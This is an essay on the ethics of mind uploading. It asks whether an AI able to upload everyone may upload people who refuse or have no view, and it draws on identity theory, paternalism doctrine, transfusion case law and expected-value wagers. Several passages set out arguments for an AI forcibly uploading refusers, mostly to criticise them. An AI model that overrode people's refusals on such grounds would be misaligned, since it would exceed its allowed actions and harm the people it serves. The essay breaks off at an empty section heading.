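# Consent to Mind Uploading: May an AI Upload People Who Refuse or Have No View?

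## What is uploading, and why is it disputed whether anyone survives it?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which a machine scans a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its workings. The result is called an upload. If the procedure worked, the upload would remember the scanned person's childhood, recognise their friends and answer to their name. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be that person. Some hold that the person goes on living as the upload. Others hold that the person dies in the scanner, and that the upload is either a new person or an unconscious program with that person's memories.

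The disagreement could stay academic if everyone chose for themselves. It becomes a practical problem if an AI can upload every living human. Such an AI could upload a whole ageing population to protect it from disease, including people who had refused and people who had never thought about it. Anyone who believes that people survive uploading may see little reason to exclude them. Whether that belief could justify uploading them without consent depends first on what uploading does to a person.

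### How uploading would work

Uploading someone requires emulation, which takes more than a program that talks like them. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

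The method closest to present laboratory work is destructive scanning, also known as scan-and-copy. Technicians fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, remove it, and cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images each section. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers must still give the neurons and their connections (synapses) the right working properties, either from recordings of the living brain or by inference from its structure. They must also supply a real or virtual body through which the model can sense and act. In today's laboratories the animal is dead before the slicing starts, but for a living person the procedure itself would destroy the brain.

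Gradual replacement would leave the brain in place and change its parts. In the usual version, a microscopic device sits beside a neuron, records how it responds to its inputs, and then takes over its role. The process repeats until no biological neurons remain, and the patient might be awake throughout. Even a process that took 100 days would be fast at the level of neurons. Wiley and Koene (2016) calculate in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that it would have to replace 10,000 of them every second.

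Non-destructive copying would scan the brain without harming it, so the original and the upload would both exist afterwards. No current instrument is close to doing this, since functional MRI and EEG can monitor a whole living brain but cannot pick out single neurons. Non-destructive copying matters here mainly as a test for theories of survival. Below, "uploading" means the destructive kind unless otherwise stated.

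Nobody has uploaded a human or even a fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the largest brain map to date, which covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and mapping it is not yet possible. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and people on social media took it for an upload. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that controllers trained in advance move the body, a small number of modelled neurons steer those controllers, and learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed, adds in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that such a body can make almost any signal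 look like fly behaviour, and that a model without an individual's memories is a generic model. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the neurons' electrical properties. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, spike by spike. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human emulation is probably a few decades away. The ethical argument assumes an AI that has closed these gaps and can upload everyone.

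### What happens to the person

Closing them would not settle who, if anyone, wakes up. On the survival view, the person who was scanned goes on living as the upload. The main reason for this view is a theory of personal identity on which psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits, makes someone today the same person as someone years ago. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being seven, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being seven. The chain holds even though most of the matter in her body has been replaced. A good upload would extend the chain about as faithfully as a night's sleep does.

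Eric Olson's survey *Self* contrasts this theory with the view that brute physical facts decide whether we persist, and that psychology is irrelevant. Animalists, for instance, hold that each of us is a human organism, which lasts as long as its life does. Slicing up the brain ends that life. This leads to the replacement view, that the person who was scanned dies and a new conscious person begins, who has the same memories and sincerely but falsely believes they are memories of their own life. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist, expressed a similar view in an interview for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, saying "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts."

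Another reason for caution does not depend on attachment to the body. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares personal identity with fatherhood. Before anyone knew of DNA, a reasonable person might have thought that, in doubtful cases, being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as such by the family. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about a great deal. A future science of consciousness might likewise show that a person can have only one successor, or that an emulation on a standard computer is a different person. Kent does not predict this, but the analogy weakens the inference from "we know of nothing beyond psychological continuity" to "there is nothing beyond it".

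On the death view, the person dies and the upload is not conscious, so nobody takes their place. The doubt is whether software can be conscious, since consciousness may depend on a system's material as well as its organisation, a possibility that Kent leaves open. The standard argument against the death view uses the gradual method, and *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as a challenge to be answered. The argument holds that replacing one neuron with a chip that does exactly the same job leaves the person's experience unchanged. Repeating this for every neuron produces a silicon brain that functions just as the original did, so it must be conscious too.

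Much depends on the premise that experience stays the same. A chip that preserves function also preserves speech, so the patient would go on reporting that all was well even if experience were fading. An independent measure of consciousness could show whether it was, but, as Lienkaemper points out, scientists have not agreed on one. A different worry is that consciousness needs a body and surroundings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers that the computer can simulate those too, which seems right, though it makes the task larger. So the death view may still be true, even though most respondents to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought conscious computers possible in principle.

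### Parfit's teletransporter

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), doubted that "will it be me?" always has an answer. His best-known illustration is the teletransporter, a machine that copies all of a traveller's cells, destroys them, and transmits a blueprint to a distant place, where another machine builds an indistinguishable body and mind. Has the traveller survived? *Realism about the external world* (2026) retells the case and then describes a harder variant, in which the machine recreates only some of the cells. If it recreates one cell in a hundred, nearly everyone would say yes. If the answer must always be yes or no, then at some point between one percent and all of the cells, a few more determine whether the traveller lives or dies. Parfit found that incredible. He concluded that the question is empty in the middle cases, because someone who knew every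 fact about the cells and the memories would have nothing left to find out.

Parfit also concluded that identity is not what matters. He thought we should care instead about psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called Relation R. This relation holds between the traveller and the replica whether or not they are the same person. His view gives advocates of uploading only limited support, because it implies that uploading could be about as good as surviving, not that it is surviving. It also rests on a judgement about what to care about. A woman who agrees with Parfit on all the facts and still wants her own body to go on living has made no factual mistake, though Parfit would think her concern misplaced.

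### Does the method make a difference?

David Chalmers's chapter *Uploading* (2014) gives one argument against survival and one for it, both parallel to arguments about teletransportation. The argument against survival starts from non-destructive copying. If the patient leaves the clinic after being copied, few people would say that she is the program on the computer, and it is hard to see how killing her could turn the program into her. Wiley and Koene respond that minds can branch, so the patient and the upload would be equal descendants of one earlier person. This view is consistent, but the patient would have to accept that her death matters less because the upload exists.

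The optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement, where no single step looks fatal. Many people believe a person would survive this but not scan-and-copy. Wiley and Koene, who have both worked in organisations that promote brain preservation or emulation, argue that this combination of views is untenable. They assume that both methods work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, identical to the atom. They then add an intermediate case, in which artificial neurons spread through the brain, pair with the biological ones, learn to imitate them, and all take over at once when a master switch is flipped.

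The remaining difference between scan-and-copy and the master switch is how far the brain's functions move. Scan-and-copy moves them across a room, while the master switch moves them some tens of microns (thousandths of a millimetre), from each neuron to the device next to it. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected in 2012 that uploading would require a person to jump discontinuously from brain to computer. Wiley and Koene reply that functions jump in every version, because a neuron and its substitute cannot occupy the same spot, and that over a whole brain the small jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Anyone who thinks distance matters must name the distance at which survival becomes death, or else say that survival fades as distance grows, so that two identical brains contain different shares of the original person.

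Speed raises the same problem between the master switch and slow replacement. If replacing 10,000 neurons a second is safe and replacing all of them at once is fatal, what about a million a second, which would take about a day? Wiley and Koene see no principled place to draw the line, and they use Occam's razor, the preference for theories with fewer assumptions, to conclude that neither distance nor speed affects survival. On this argument, a person survives either both scan-and-copy and gradual replacement or neither, but the argument does not establish which. Wiley and Koene favour survival, but someone certain that scan-and-copy kills could accept every step and conclude that gradual replacement kills too.

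A believer in physical continuity can reply that identity over time may depend on history as well as on the finished product, which is a better reply than naming a speed at which replacement becomes fatal. Two coins can match atom for atom, though only one of them was in my pocket this morning. If persons are like coins in this respect, the stipulation that both methods yield the same object proves very little. An animalist can even say where survival ends, because in-place replacement, fast or slow, leaves a living body around the new brain, whereas scanning a brain into a computer does not. Wiley and Koene's argument works well against people who favour the gradual method only because it feels gentler, but it is weaker against someone with a worked-out theory of what a person is.

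They liken a person to a book or a song, which outlasts any one copy. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object like these, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. We would then have to reject the leading theories of personal identity, which assume that a mind is a particular thing.

### Why the dispute bears on consent

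Medical ethicists commonly require three things for valid consent. The person must have capacity, meaning the ability to understand the choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. They must have adequate information about the procedure, its risks and the alternatives. And they must decide voluntarily, free from coercion and manipulation. A patient who signs under threat has not validly consented, and neither has one who believed she was agreeing to an ordinary brain scan.

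The requirement that consent be informed is unusually hard to meet for uploading, because nobody can tell candidates whether they will survive it. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation causes a stroke, but watching earlier uploads would not help much, since a faithful upload would behave the same whichever of the three views is correct. The most anyone can honestly do is explain the dispute. A competent adult who understands it and wants to go ahead can presumably still consent, much as patients consent to experimental treatment with unknown results.

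People who accept uploading on those terms are the easy case. A refuser is a competent person who has considered uploading and says no. A person without a view has neither accepted nor refused, like an infant, a man with advanced dementia who never heard of uploading, or a healthy adult who has read about it for years and cannot decide. Uploading a refuser overrides their decision, while uploading someone who has no view overrides no decision but is still done without their permission.

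Suppose a woman of seventy with a failing heart has thought about uploading and refuses it, and an AI uploads her anyway. If the survival view is true, the AI has moved her out of a dying body and she is still alive. On the replacement view, it has killed her and created someone who remembers refusing. On the death view, it has killed her and left a program running. Surgeons and unwilling patients may disagree about an operation, but they usually agree on who will wake up if it goes well. With uploading, the woman may be dead even if the scan is flawless and the upload is cheerful.

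## If uploading is survival, may a refusal be overridden?

Suppose, setting aside any chance of error, that the survival view is true and the AI knows it. The woman of seventy with the failing heart will die within a week if the AI leaves her alone and will go on living if it uploads her, but she still says no. Since the scan would not kill her, the case for overriding her refusal is about as strong as it could be. Her position resembles that of a patient who refuses an operation that would almost certainly save her, and philosophers and judges have long argued about such patients.

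### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended what is now called the harm principle, that society may use force against a person only to protect the interests of others. If a person's conduct concerns only themselves, others may advise, instruct, persuade or avoid them, but may not compel them. The woman's refusal does affect her children, who will grieve. But Mill accepted that people legitimately cause one another pain and loss in pursuing their own ends, and an AI that uploaded her to spare her children would not be acting for her good.

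Mill thought an official may seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, if there is no time to warn him. He saw no real infringement of liberty in this, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". But if the harm is only a risk and not a certainty, Mill held that only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Others may then warn him but must let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or distracted to think.

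The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses a variant of this case to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. The walker speaks only Japanese, and nobody present can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and means to die, the soft paternalist would let him cross. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even then.

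The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism but rejected hard paternalism, because he thought a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". Richard Arneson sets out and attacks this position in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. For Feinberg, a choice deserves protection if it is voluntary enough. Coercion, mistakes about relevant facts, emotions that impair clear thinking, bad reasoning and haste all make a choice less voluntary. A choice must be more voluntary when the harm it risks is greater or harder to reverse.

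By Feinberg's sliding standard, a dying person's refusal of uploading would have to be very voluntary. A healthy woman of thirty can refuse today and accept next year, but she could not reverse an upload that sliced her brain. The standard therefore gives an AI a reason to question a refusal urgently only when death is close.

### Patients who refuse blood

The closest real cases involve Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. In 1979 a Canadian doctor gave blood to Georgette Malette, an unconscious car-crash victim, although he knew she carried a card refusing it under any circumstances. She survived and sued him. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal held him liable for battery, with damages of $20,000.

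The Court of Appeal in England stated the principle in *Re T* (1992). Lord Donaldson wrote that a competent adult may refuse treatment, even if refusing leads to an early death, whether the reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent".

Yet the judges in that case allowed the transfusion. Miss T was about twenty, 34 weeks pregnant, ill with pneumonia after a road accident, and taking a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a devout Witness, but Miss T had never formally joined the faith. She said twice that she did not want blood, both times shortly after being alone with her mother. She asked whether the hospital could use something else, such as sugar solutions. A doctor said that it could, though these carried oxygen less well, and that transfusions were not often necessary. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and she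 became critically ill.

The trial judge found that she had never decided to refuse blood even if she would die without it, and that the hospital had misinformed her about the alternatives. The appeal judges upheld his ruling. Lord Donaldson thought there was also ample evidence that she had been too ill, and too much under her mother's influence, to make a binding decision. He said that a refusal covers only what the patient meant it to cover, and fails if it rests on a false assumption. Doctors may therefore ask whether a patient really made the decision and what she thought she was refusing, but they may not override her just because her decision was unwise.

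In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood in writing but received it during emergency surgery in Madrid. A Spanish judge had authorised the treatment after being wrongly told that she had refused all treatment, and only verbally. The court accepted that the doctors had saved her life but held unanimously that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life. It added that if doctors in an emergency make reasonable efforts to find out what a patient wants and real doubt remains, they should save the patient's life.

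The law can be wrong about morality, but anyone who thinks survival is enough to justify overriding a refusal has to explain why Malette's doctor owed her damages even though she lived.

### Hayworth's argument

People who refuse uploading may be making a mistake that people who refuse blood transfusions are not. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) makes the case with a story. A man learns that an aneurysm deep in his brain is about to burst. A surgeon offers an untested operation that would cool him to 10°C and stop his heart and all communication between his neurons for an hour. The man has read that the conscious self emerges from the brain's activity, so he concludes that he would not come back, or that something like a zombie would come back in his place. He declines and dies a week later. Within a few years, the surgeon is curing patients like him.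 When the man's son hears the story as an adult, he decides that bad philosophy killed his father.

The operation is real, and surgeons have used it to a limited extent since the late 1950s. Many of their patients have gone on to lead normal lives. Hayworth predicts that our grandchildren will say of us what the son said of his father. He thinks people who reject uploading confuse themselves with their moment-to-moment experience, which is a poor guide to what a person has kept or lost. A hiker alone in the woods could have a stroke that destroyed his understanding of speech and notice nothing until he got home and his wife spoke to him. Hayworth argues that a lifetime's store of memories, skills and ways of perceiving makes the hiker the person he is, and that uploading would copy that store.

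Hayworth never proposes uploading anyone by force. He writes that a doctor today would simply show the man hundreds of reports of successful operations. But an AI could use his essay to argue for force. It could argue that uploading would save the refuser's life, and that she refuses because she falsely believes it would kill her. On this argument, a choice based on such a mistake is not voluntary enough to deserve protection, so the AI may override her refusal.

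How well this works depends on why a person refuses. Suppose three competent people are dying of heart failure and all refuse to be uploaded.

### Maria, who misunderstands the procedure

Maria thinks uploading means training a chatbot on her letters and then disposing of her body. She wants to live and does not know that she is refusing a way to do so. Mill's argument applies to her, because she does not desire what her choice will bring about. Lord Donaldson's reasoning in *Re T* supports the same conclusion, since her refusal rests on a false assumption.

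The conditions on Mill's permission still apply, however. If Maria has an hour left, the AI should spend it explaining. A man whom an official pulls back from a bridge can still cross once he has heard the warning, but the scan would permanently take away Maria's choice. Keeping her heart going until she understands would be the closest match to seizing the man. The argument extends to the scan itself only if she is about to die and the AI cannot delay her death.

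Not every gap in a person's knowledge invalidates her refusal. Lord Donaldson required only that a patient know "in broad terms" what a procedure is and what it does. If an AI ignored refusals from everyone who could not explain how software traces a neuron, it would ignore nearly all of them, and the same standard would invalidate most people's consent.

### Paul, who thinks the upload would be someone else

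Paul has read everything about uploading and can describe the scan in detail. He agrees that the upload will remember his wedding and love his daughter, but he believes it will be another man. He refuses because he wants to live and expects the scan to kill him. If the survival view is true, he is wrong about whether he would survive, which is what matters most to him.

There is a serious case for treating Paul like Maria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak paternalist as someone who would correct people's mistakes about facts but not about values. A weak paternalist would stop a man from jumping out of a window if he thinks he will float to the ground, but not if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Paul wants to stay alive and is rejecting the only way to do so. Arneson illustrates Feinberg's view with someone who reaches for the table salt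 and picks up a shaker of white poison. Paul makes the reverse error by mistaking his medicine for poison.

But Paul has been told what is in the shaker and does not believe it. Mill's official could use force because there was no time to warn the walker about the bridge. The example does not settle whether the official may stop a walker who hears the warning, inspects the planks and decides that the official is wrong.

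*Belief and mental capacity*, on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes a version of this problem that English judges have faced. Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had a rare mitochondrial disease. She did not believe her doctors when they told her she was near death, and she wanted to seek experimental treatment in North America and "die trying to live". In 2023 a judge ruled that her disbelief left her unable to weigh what the doctors had told her, and that she therefore lacked the capacity to decide. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in 2024, after her death. It held that disbelief may be a sign that a patient cannot understand or weigh information, but does not prove it.

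Sudiksha's doctors had told her what they believed and failed to persuade her, whereas Miss T's had misinformed her. Paul's situation is closer to Sudiksha's. If a patient can reject a medical consensus about her own organs without automatically losing the right to decide, it is hard to see how Paul could lose that right by rejecting a theory of personal identity.

A follower of Feinberg might answer that the stakes are so high that even a carefully considered error makes Paul's refusal insufficiently voluntary. This stretches the idea of voluntariness a long way. Arneson warns that setting the standard too high trivialises soft paternalism as a defence of self-determination. Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar who thinks hard paternalism is sometimes justified, argues that Feinberg had already stretched the "soft" label to cover some hard paternalism. A stricter standard would also make valid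 consent harder to give. A man who accepts uploading because he wrongly believes it will transfer his soul has reached the right answer for a wrong reason, and he would presumably fail the same test.

### Is Paul wrong about a fact?

It is also doubtful that Paul's mistake is factual. Watching the procedure would correct Maria's error, but nothing similar would correct Paul, because he and the AI already agree about what happens to the neurons and what the upload will remember. Parfit thought that in some cases a person who knew all this would have nothing left to find out. If uploading is such a case, the AI has no further fact to show Paul, and "it won't be me" partly expresses what he cares about, which is the continued life of a particular human animal.

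Hayworth concedes that science gives us no value judgments and that it is up to each of us to decide what to identify as our "true self". He thinks the facts let us identify with our store of memories, with the momentary point of view that all humans share, or with some combination of the two. Someone who identifies with her living body has chosen neither, and she need not have fallen for the illusion he describes. If the choice is hers, his essay does not justify an AI in correcting it by force.

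A defender of force can fairly reply that we are assuming the survival view is true, so Paul is mistaken. Even so, Paul may be refusing both because he believes he will die and because he is attached to his body. One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether he would accept if he came to believe that the upload would be him. If he would, the false belief explains his refusal, and the comparison with the bridge has some force, though a guess about what he would say is not his consent. If he would still refuse, correcting the belief would not change his decision.

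Religious refusals mix belief and value in the same way. Lord Donaldson supposed that Miss T's mother would care far more about her daughter's eternal salvation than about the length of her daughter's life on earth. That concern depends on a factual claim about what happens after death, and judges do not try to find out whether it is true before they respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal.

They have also been wary of the idea that such beliefs are not really the believer's own. Hayworth writes that the major religions have "brainwashed" most people into rejecting scientific materialism. Taken literally, this would mean that religious refusals of uploading are not voluntary, but a person can learn a belief from others and still hold it as their own. Russian courts reasoned similarly to Hayworth when they attributed Witnesses' refusals of blood to pressure from their community in Moscow. In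 *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow v. Russia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the authenticity of a refusal is a legitimate concern, but it found no evidence of improper pressure. Many Witnesses had decided before any emergency arose and carried cards to prove it.

Paul has understood the offer, heard the case against his view and kept to it, so he is more like a Witness than like Mill's walker, though people who share Hayworth's confidence will still see him as the man with the aneurysm. The AI may keep arguing with him for as long as he will listen.

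### Ingrid, who does not want that life

Ingrid accepts the survival view and expects that she would wake up as the upload, but she does not want to. Her husband is dead, she considers her life complete, and she has no wish to spend centuries without her body on machines that an AI maintains.

Mill's argument fails for Ingrid because she understands what refusing will lead to and refuses anyway. Hayworth's fails too, since she already agrees with him about what a person is. Only hard paternalism could justify uploading her, and it would have to justify more than stopping her. Mill's official returns the walker to the situation he was in before, whereas an AI that uploaded Ingrid would put her into a kind of life she had considered and rejected, and she might have no way to leave it.

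### When the loss is very great

Arneson thinks hard paternalism is sometimes justified, because no right holds whatever the consequences. The right to decide for oneself protects an important interest, but a seat-belt law barely affects that interest, while a theocracy that dictates how everyone must live nearly destroys it. He thinks it is fanatical to insist on the right absolutely when the interference is slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous.

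Arneson's test case is Tom, a young man who is neither ill nor deceived. He wants to die because of a disappointment, perhaps because someone else adopted the rabbit he had hoped to get from an animal shelter. He knows he would get over it. Feinberg's principles seem to imply that nobody may stop him by force. Arneson finds this very hard to accept, and most people would probably agree. He proposes that we each have a duty to make something worthwhile of our lives, and that coercion might be justified when someone fails egregiously in that duty.

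He also argues from fairness. People differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they choose, and a ban on hard paternalism suits those who choose well but leaves the rest to their mistakes. Uploading would strengthen this argument, because if it offered centuries of good life, people who reasoned badly about it would lose more than anyone has ever lost through a bad decision.

Still, forced uploading meets only half of Arneson's condition, because the gain might be enormous but the interference would not be slight. It would determine what sort of body Ingrid has, where she lives and who controls the machine she depends on, so it is much closer to the theocracy than to the seat belt. The duty Arneson describes also weakens in extreme old age, as life has less to offer. An advocate of force could answer that uploading would restore what age had taken away. But Ingrid has already made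 something of her life, and a duty to live a worthwhile life doesn't require her to live as long as possible.

Tom's case is harder if he has the heart failure and refuses uploading out of pique, because his former girlfriend has chosen it. Anyone who would drag him off a roof may feel that the AI should upload him too. But his rescuers could hold him for a week and release him once his mood had passed, whereas the AI could not return him to his old brain. Some people will think this difference too small to justify letting him die at twenty-two. Even if they are right, the argument covers only frivolous refusals, and neither Ingrid's refusal nor a Witness's is frivolous. To justify uploading Ingrid, a hard paternalist would have to rely on the size of the loss alone, and that would equally justify forcing a blood transfusion on a young Witness with sixty years ahead of her.

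Another argument for forced uploading is based on freedom. Mill approved of laws that make a contract unenforceable if a man sells himself into slavery by it, because he would be giving up all his future liberty in a single act. Death also ends a person's liberty, so perhaps nobody should be free to choose it by refusing rescue. But a court that declines to enforce a slavery contract leaves the man free and imposes nothing on him, whereas forced uploading imposes a great deal. If the argument worked, it would also justify overriding every fatal refusal of medical treatment.

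### Believing in survival and rejecting force

People who believe uploading is survival can consistently reject forced uploading. In an online forum debate about destructive scanning, one commenter believed that a scanned person survives and the other that the person is replaced. The sceptic worried that an AI that shared the believer's view might scan everyone because it needed the space they took up. The believer objected to forced scanning because people should be able to make informed choices about their own continued existence, and said that forcing scanning on people and denying it to those who want it both interfere with this.

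The believer had already accepted that consent makes no difference to whether a person survives scanning. Any reason to respect people's wishes must therefore come from something other than survival. In Ingrid's case, for example, keeping her alive and respecting her wishes are incompatible. The believer also accepted that when people know too little, what they say they want can conflict with what they really want, which might justify helping Maria.

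The same principle limits what refusers may do to others. Paul can tell his neighbours that the scan will kill them, but on Mill's view he may not stop a neighbour who has heard him out and still wants to go. Feinberg would protect the neighbour's choice even if Paul were right, as long as it was voluntary enough and wronged nobody else. Hayworth wants this freedom for himself and objects to the law that forbids anyone to begin preserving a brain before the patient is legally dead. He compares that freedom to the right to have surgery that could save his life, which a competent adult may also refuse.

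## How should the chance of being wrong about survival be weighed?

Nobody, not even an AI, could be certain that people survive uploading. The AI might therefore kill the seventy-year-old woman with the failing heart by uploading her, or let her die when uploading would have saved her.

| | She would survive uploading | She would not survive uploading |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI uploads her** | She loses her body and any way back to it, and gains a life as an upload. | She loses whatever ordinary life she had left. Her family loses her, and gets either a new person with her memories or an unconscious program. |
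| **The AI leaves her alone** | She keeps her ordinary life but loses the years she would have had as an upload. | She keeps her ordinary life and loses nothing. |

### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that anyone offered uploading should refuse. He models his argument on Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because even a small chance of eternal paradise outweighs the burden of religious observance. Agar calls his version Searle's wager, after John Searle, who imagined himself locked in a room, answering questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in an English rule book. People outside would think someone in the room understood Chinese, but Searle would not understand any of it. Searle thought computers also process symbols without understanding them. If he was right, an upload has no conscious thoughts.

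Agar's argument does not depend on Searle being right that computers cannot think. Someone might be 80 percent confident that computers can think and defend that view vigorously, but by uploading they would still take a 20 percent chance of dying. Agar holds that a doubt of this size, or even a smaller one, makes uploading irrational.

People accept worse odds in surgery, so this needs some defence. Agar expects medicine to defeat ageing before anyone can upload, in which case a person who refuses can look forward to perhaps a thousand healthy years in her own body. He also thinks the extra benefits of uploading, such as vastly greater intelligence, would matter little to her. Most of us would prefer a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, even though the two are worth the same on average, because the first million buys most of what we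 want.

Agar also wrote that his wager requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replied that a rule against doing anything that might kill you forbids far too much. An essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies says such a rule would forbid crossing the road and getting the brain implants that Agar himself seems to favour.

Agar conceded the point in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) recounts his new argument that the risk is large enough to matter, because we should take seriously the possibility that equally well-informed opponents are right. He imagined an omniscient being who will pay you a small sum if your philosophical commitments are true and kill you if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not bet his life on it. Few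 people would for a small sum, but the prize in uploading is centuries of life. A man who would otherwise die next week might well take the bet if the prize were a cure.

Another of Levy's objections concerns the starting point. A million pounds is plenty for most people but, as the IEET explains, may do little for a multi-millionaire. People who already live for centuries might likewise care a great deal about whatever only uploading could add.

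Agar makes an exception for the dying. If uploading arrives before medicine defeats ageing, a patient with terminal cancer may have little or nothing to lose, a point he credits to the philosopher Mark Walker. Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) describes someone who learns that a massive stroke will destroy many of her memories and much of her intelligence within twelve hours. Aliens cannot prevent the stroke, but they can build a perfect replica of her with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Walker says most people he asked would choose the replica, even though the stroke would not have killed them. Their answers suggest that people will risk a lot to avoid a bad enough alternative, though they do not show that the replica is the same person.

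The woman of seventy falls under Agar's exception only if nothing else can save her. An AI able to rebuild a brain in software could perhaps also repair a heart, and then she would have a lot to lose by being uploaded.

### What the odds would have to be

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the alternative. Let p be the chance that a person survives uploading, b the years of ordinary life she has left, and u the years she would live as an upload. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose b is 40, u is 1,000, and every year counts equally. Uploading now gives her p × 1,000 years on average, and never uploading gives her 40, so uploading comes out ahead when

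p > b/u = 40/1,000 = 4 percent.

For a woman with a week to live, the threshold falls to about one in 52,000. For someone who can expect 1,000 years in her own body, as Agar imagines, it rises to 100 percent, so any doubt is a reason to refuse. Agar's claim about a 20 percent doubt therefore holds only if life as an upload is worth less than 1.25 times the life she would give up.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does the same calculation for building AI far more capable than humans. He assumes people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 if it is built and they survive, and finds that building it raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. He compares this to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

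If p were just above the threshold, an AI that maximised expected years of life would upload a healthy 40-year-old woman even though it believed the upload had a nearly 96 percent chance of killing her.

The average also doesn't show how the deaths would be distributed. If surgeons tried an operation with a 4 percent survival rate, about four in every hundred patients would live, and the surgeons would presumably stop long before they had operated on a hundred. But if the doubt is about what survival consists in, the answer is the same for everyone. Uploading eight billion people would then carry a 4 percent chance that they all lived and a 96 percent chance that they all died, rather than saving 4 percent of them.

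### Accepting a risk and imposing one

A person might reasonably accept such odds for herself, but it does not follow that anyone else may impose them on her. The taxi driver imagined in Häggström's (2025) *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, but even he asks his passengers first.

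In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects most people would think it mad to accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed soon for the prospect of living to 1,000. An advocate of the gamble could say that such people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström considers this paternalism, which he rejects at these odds. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, so he is not committed to imposing the gamble on anyone, but an AI that uploaded people because of the same calculation would be imposing it.

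Expected value can sometimes justify imposing a risk. Drivers expose pedestrians to a risk of death without asking them, and a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient whose chances are poor. But the risk to pedestrians is tiny and the surgeon can't ask the patient, whereas the AI can ask people before uploading them, and some have already refused. If a surgeon operated on a patient against her will with a 4 percent chance of success, hardly anyone would accept the average number of years gained as a defence.

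### Waiting until the end of life

A person could also live out her ordinary life and upload at the end of it. The danger is that she might die in a way that leaves no usable brain, perhaps in a fire or after years of dementia. Let q be the chance of such a death. Waiting gives her 40 ordinary years and then a (1 − q) × p chance of 1,000 more, so it beats uploading now when

b + (1 − q)pu > pu, or more simply b > qpu.

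If p is 50 percent, the break-even q is 40/500, or 8 percent. If p is 10 percent, the break-even q is 40 percent, and if survival is certain, it is 4 percent. An AI that could upload all of humanity could presumably watch for strokes and keep a scanner nearby, which might bring q below 4 percent. In that case, on this calculation, even an AI that firmly believed in survival would have no reason to upload healthy people now.

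Waiting also preserves a choice that the scan would permanently remove. If scientists discover the further facts about identity that Kent imagines, a woman still in her own body could act on them, and she could also see how uploads fare before deciding. In a forum thread on *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, one contributor relays a warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies, which would be worse than any outcome in the table above.

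Dying without a scan is irreversible too, so the case for waiting weakens as death approaches. The woman with a week left would gain only a few days by waiting.

Bostrom's models include a similar delay, during which AI becomes safer but people keep dying. He notes that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do, and they cannot all have the date that suits them. Uploading does not require a common date, so the AI could upload a dying volunteer now and leave her granddaughter alone for sixty years.

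### Whose estimate and whose caution?

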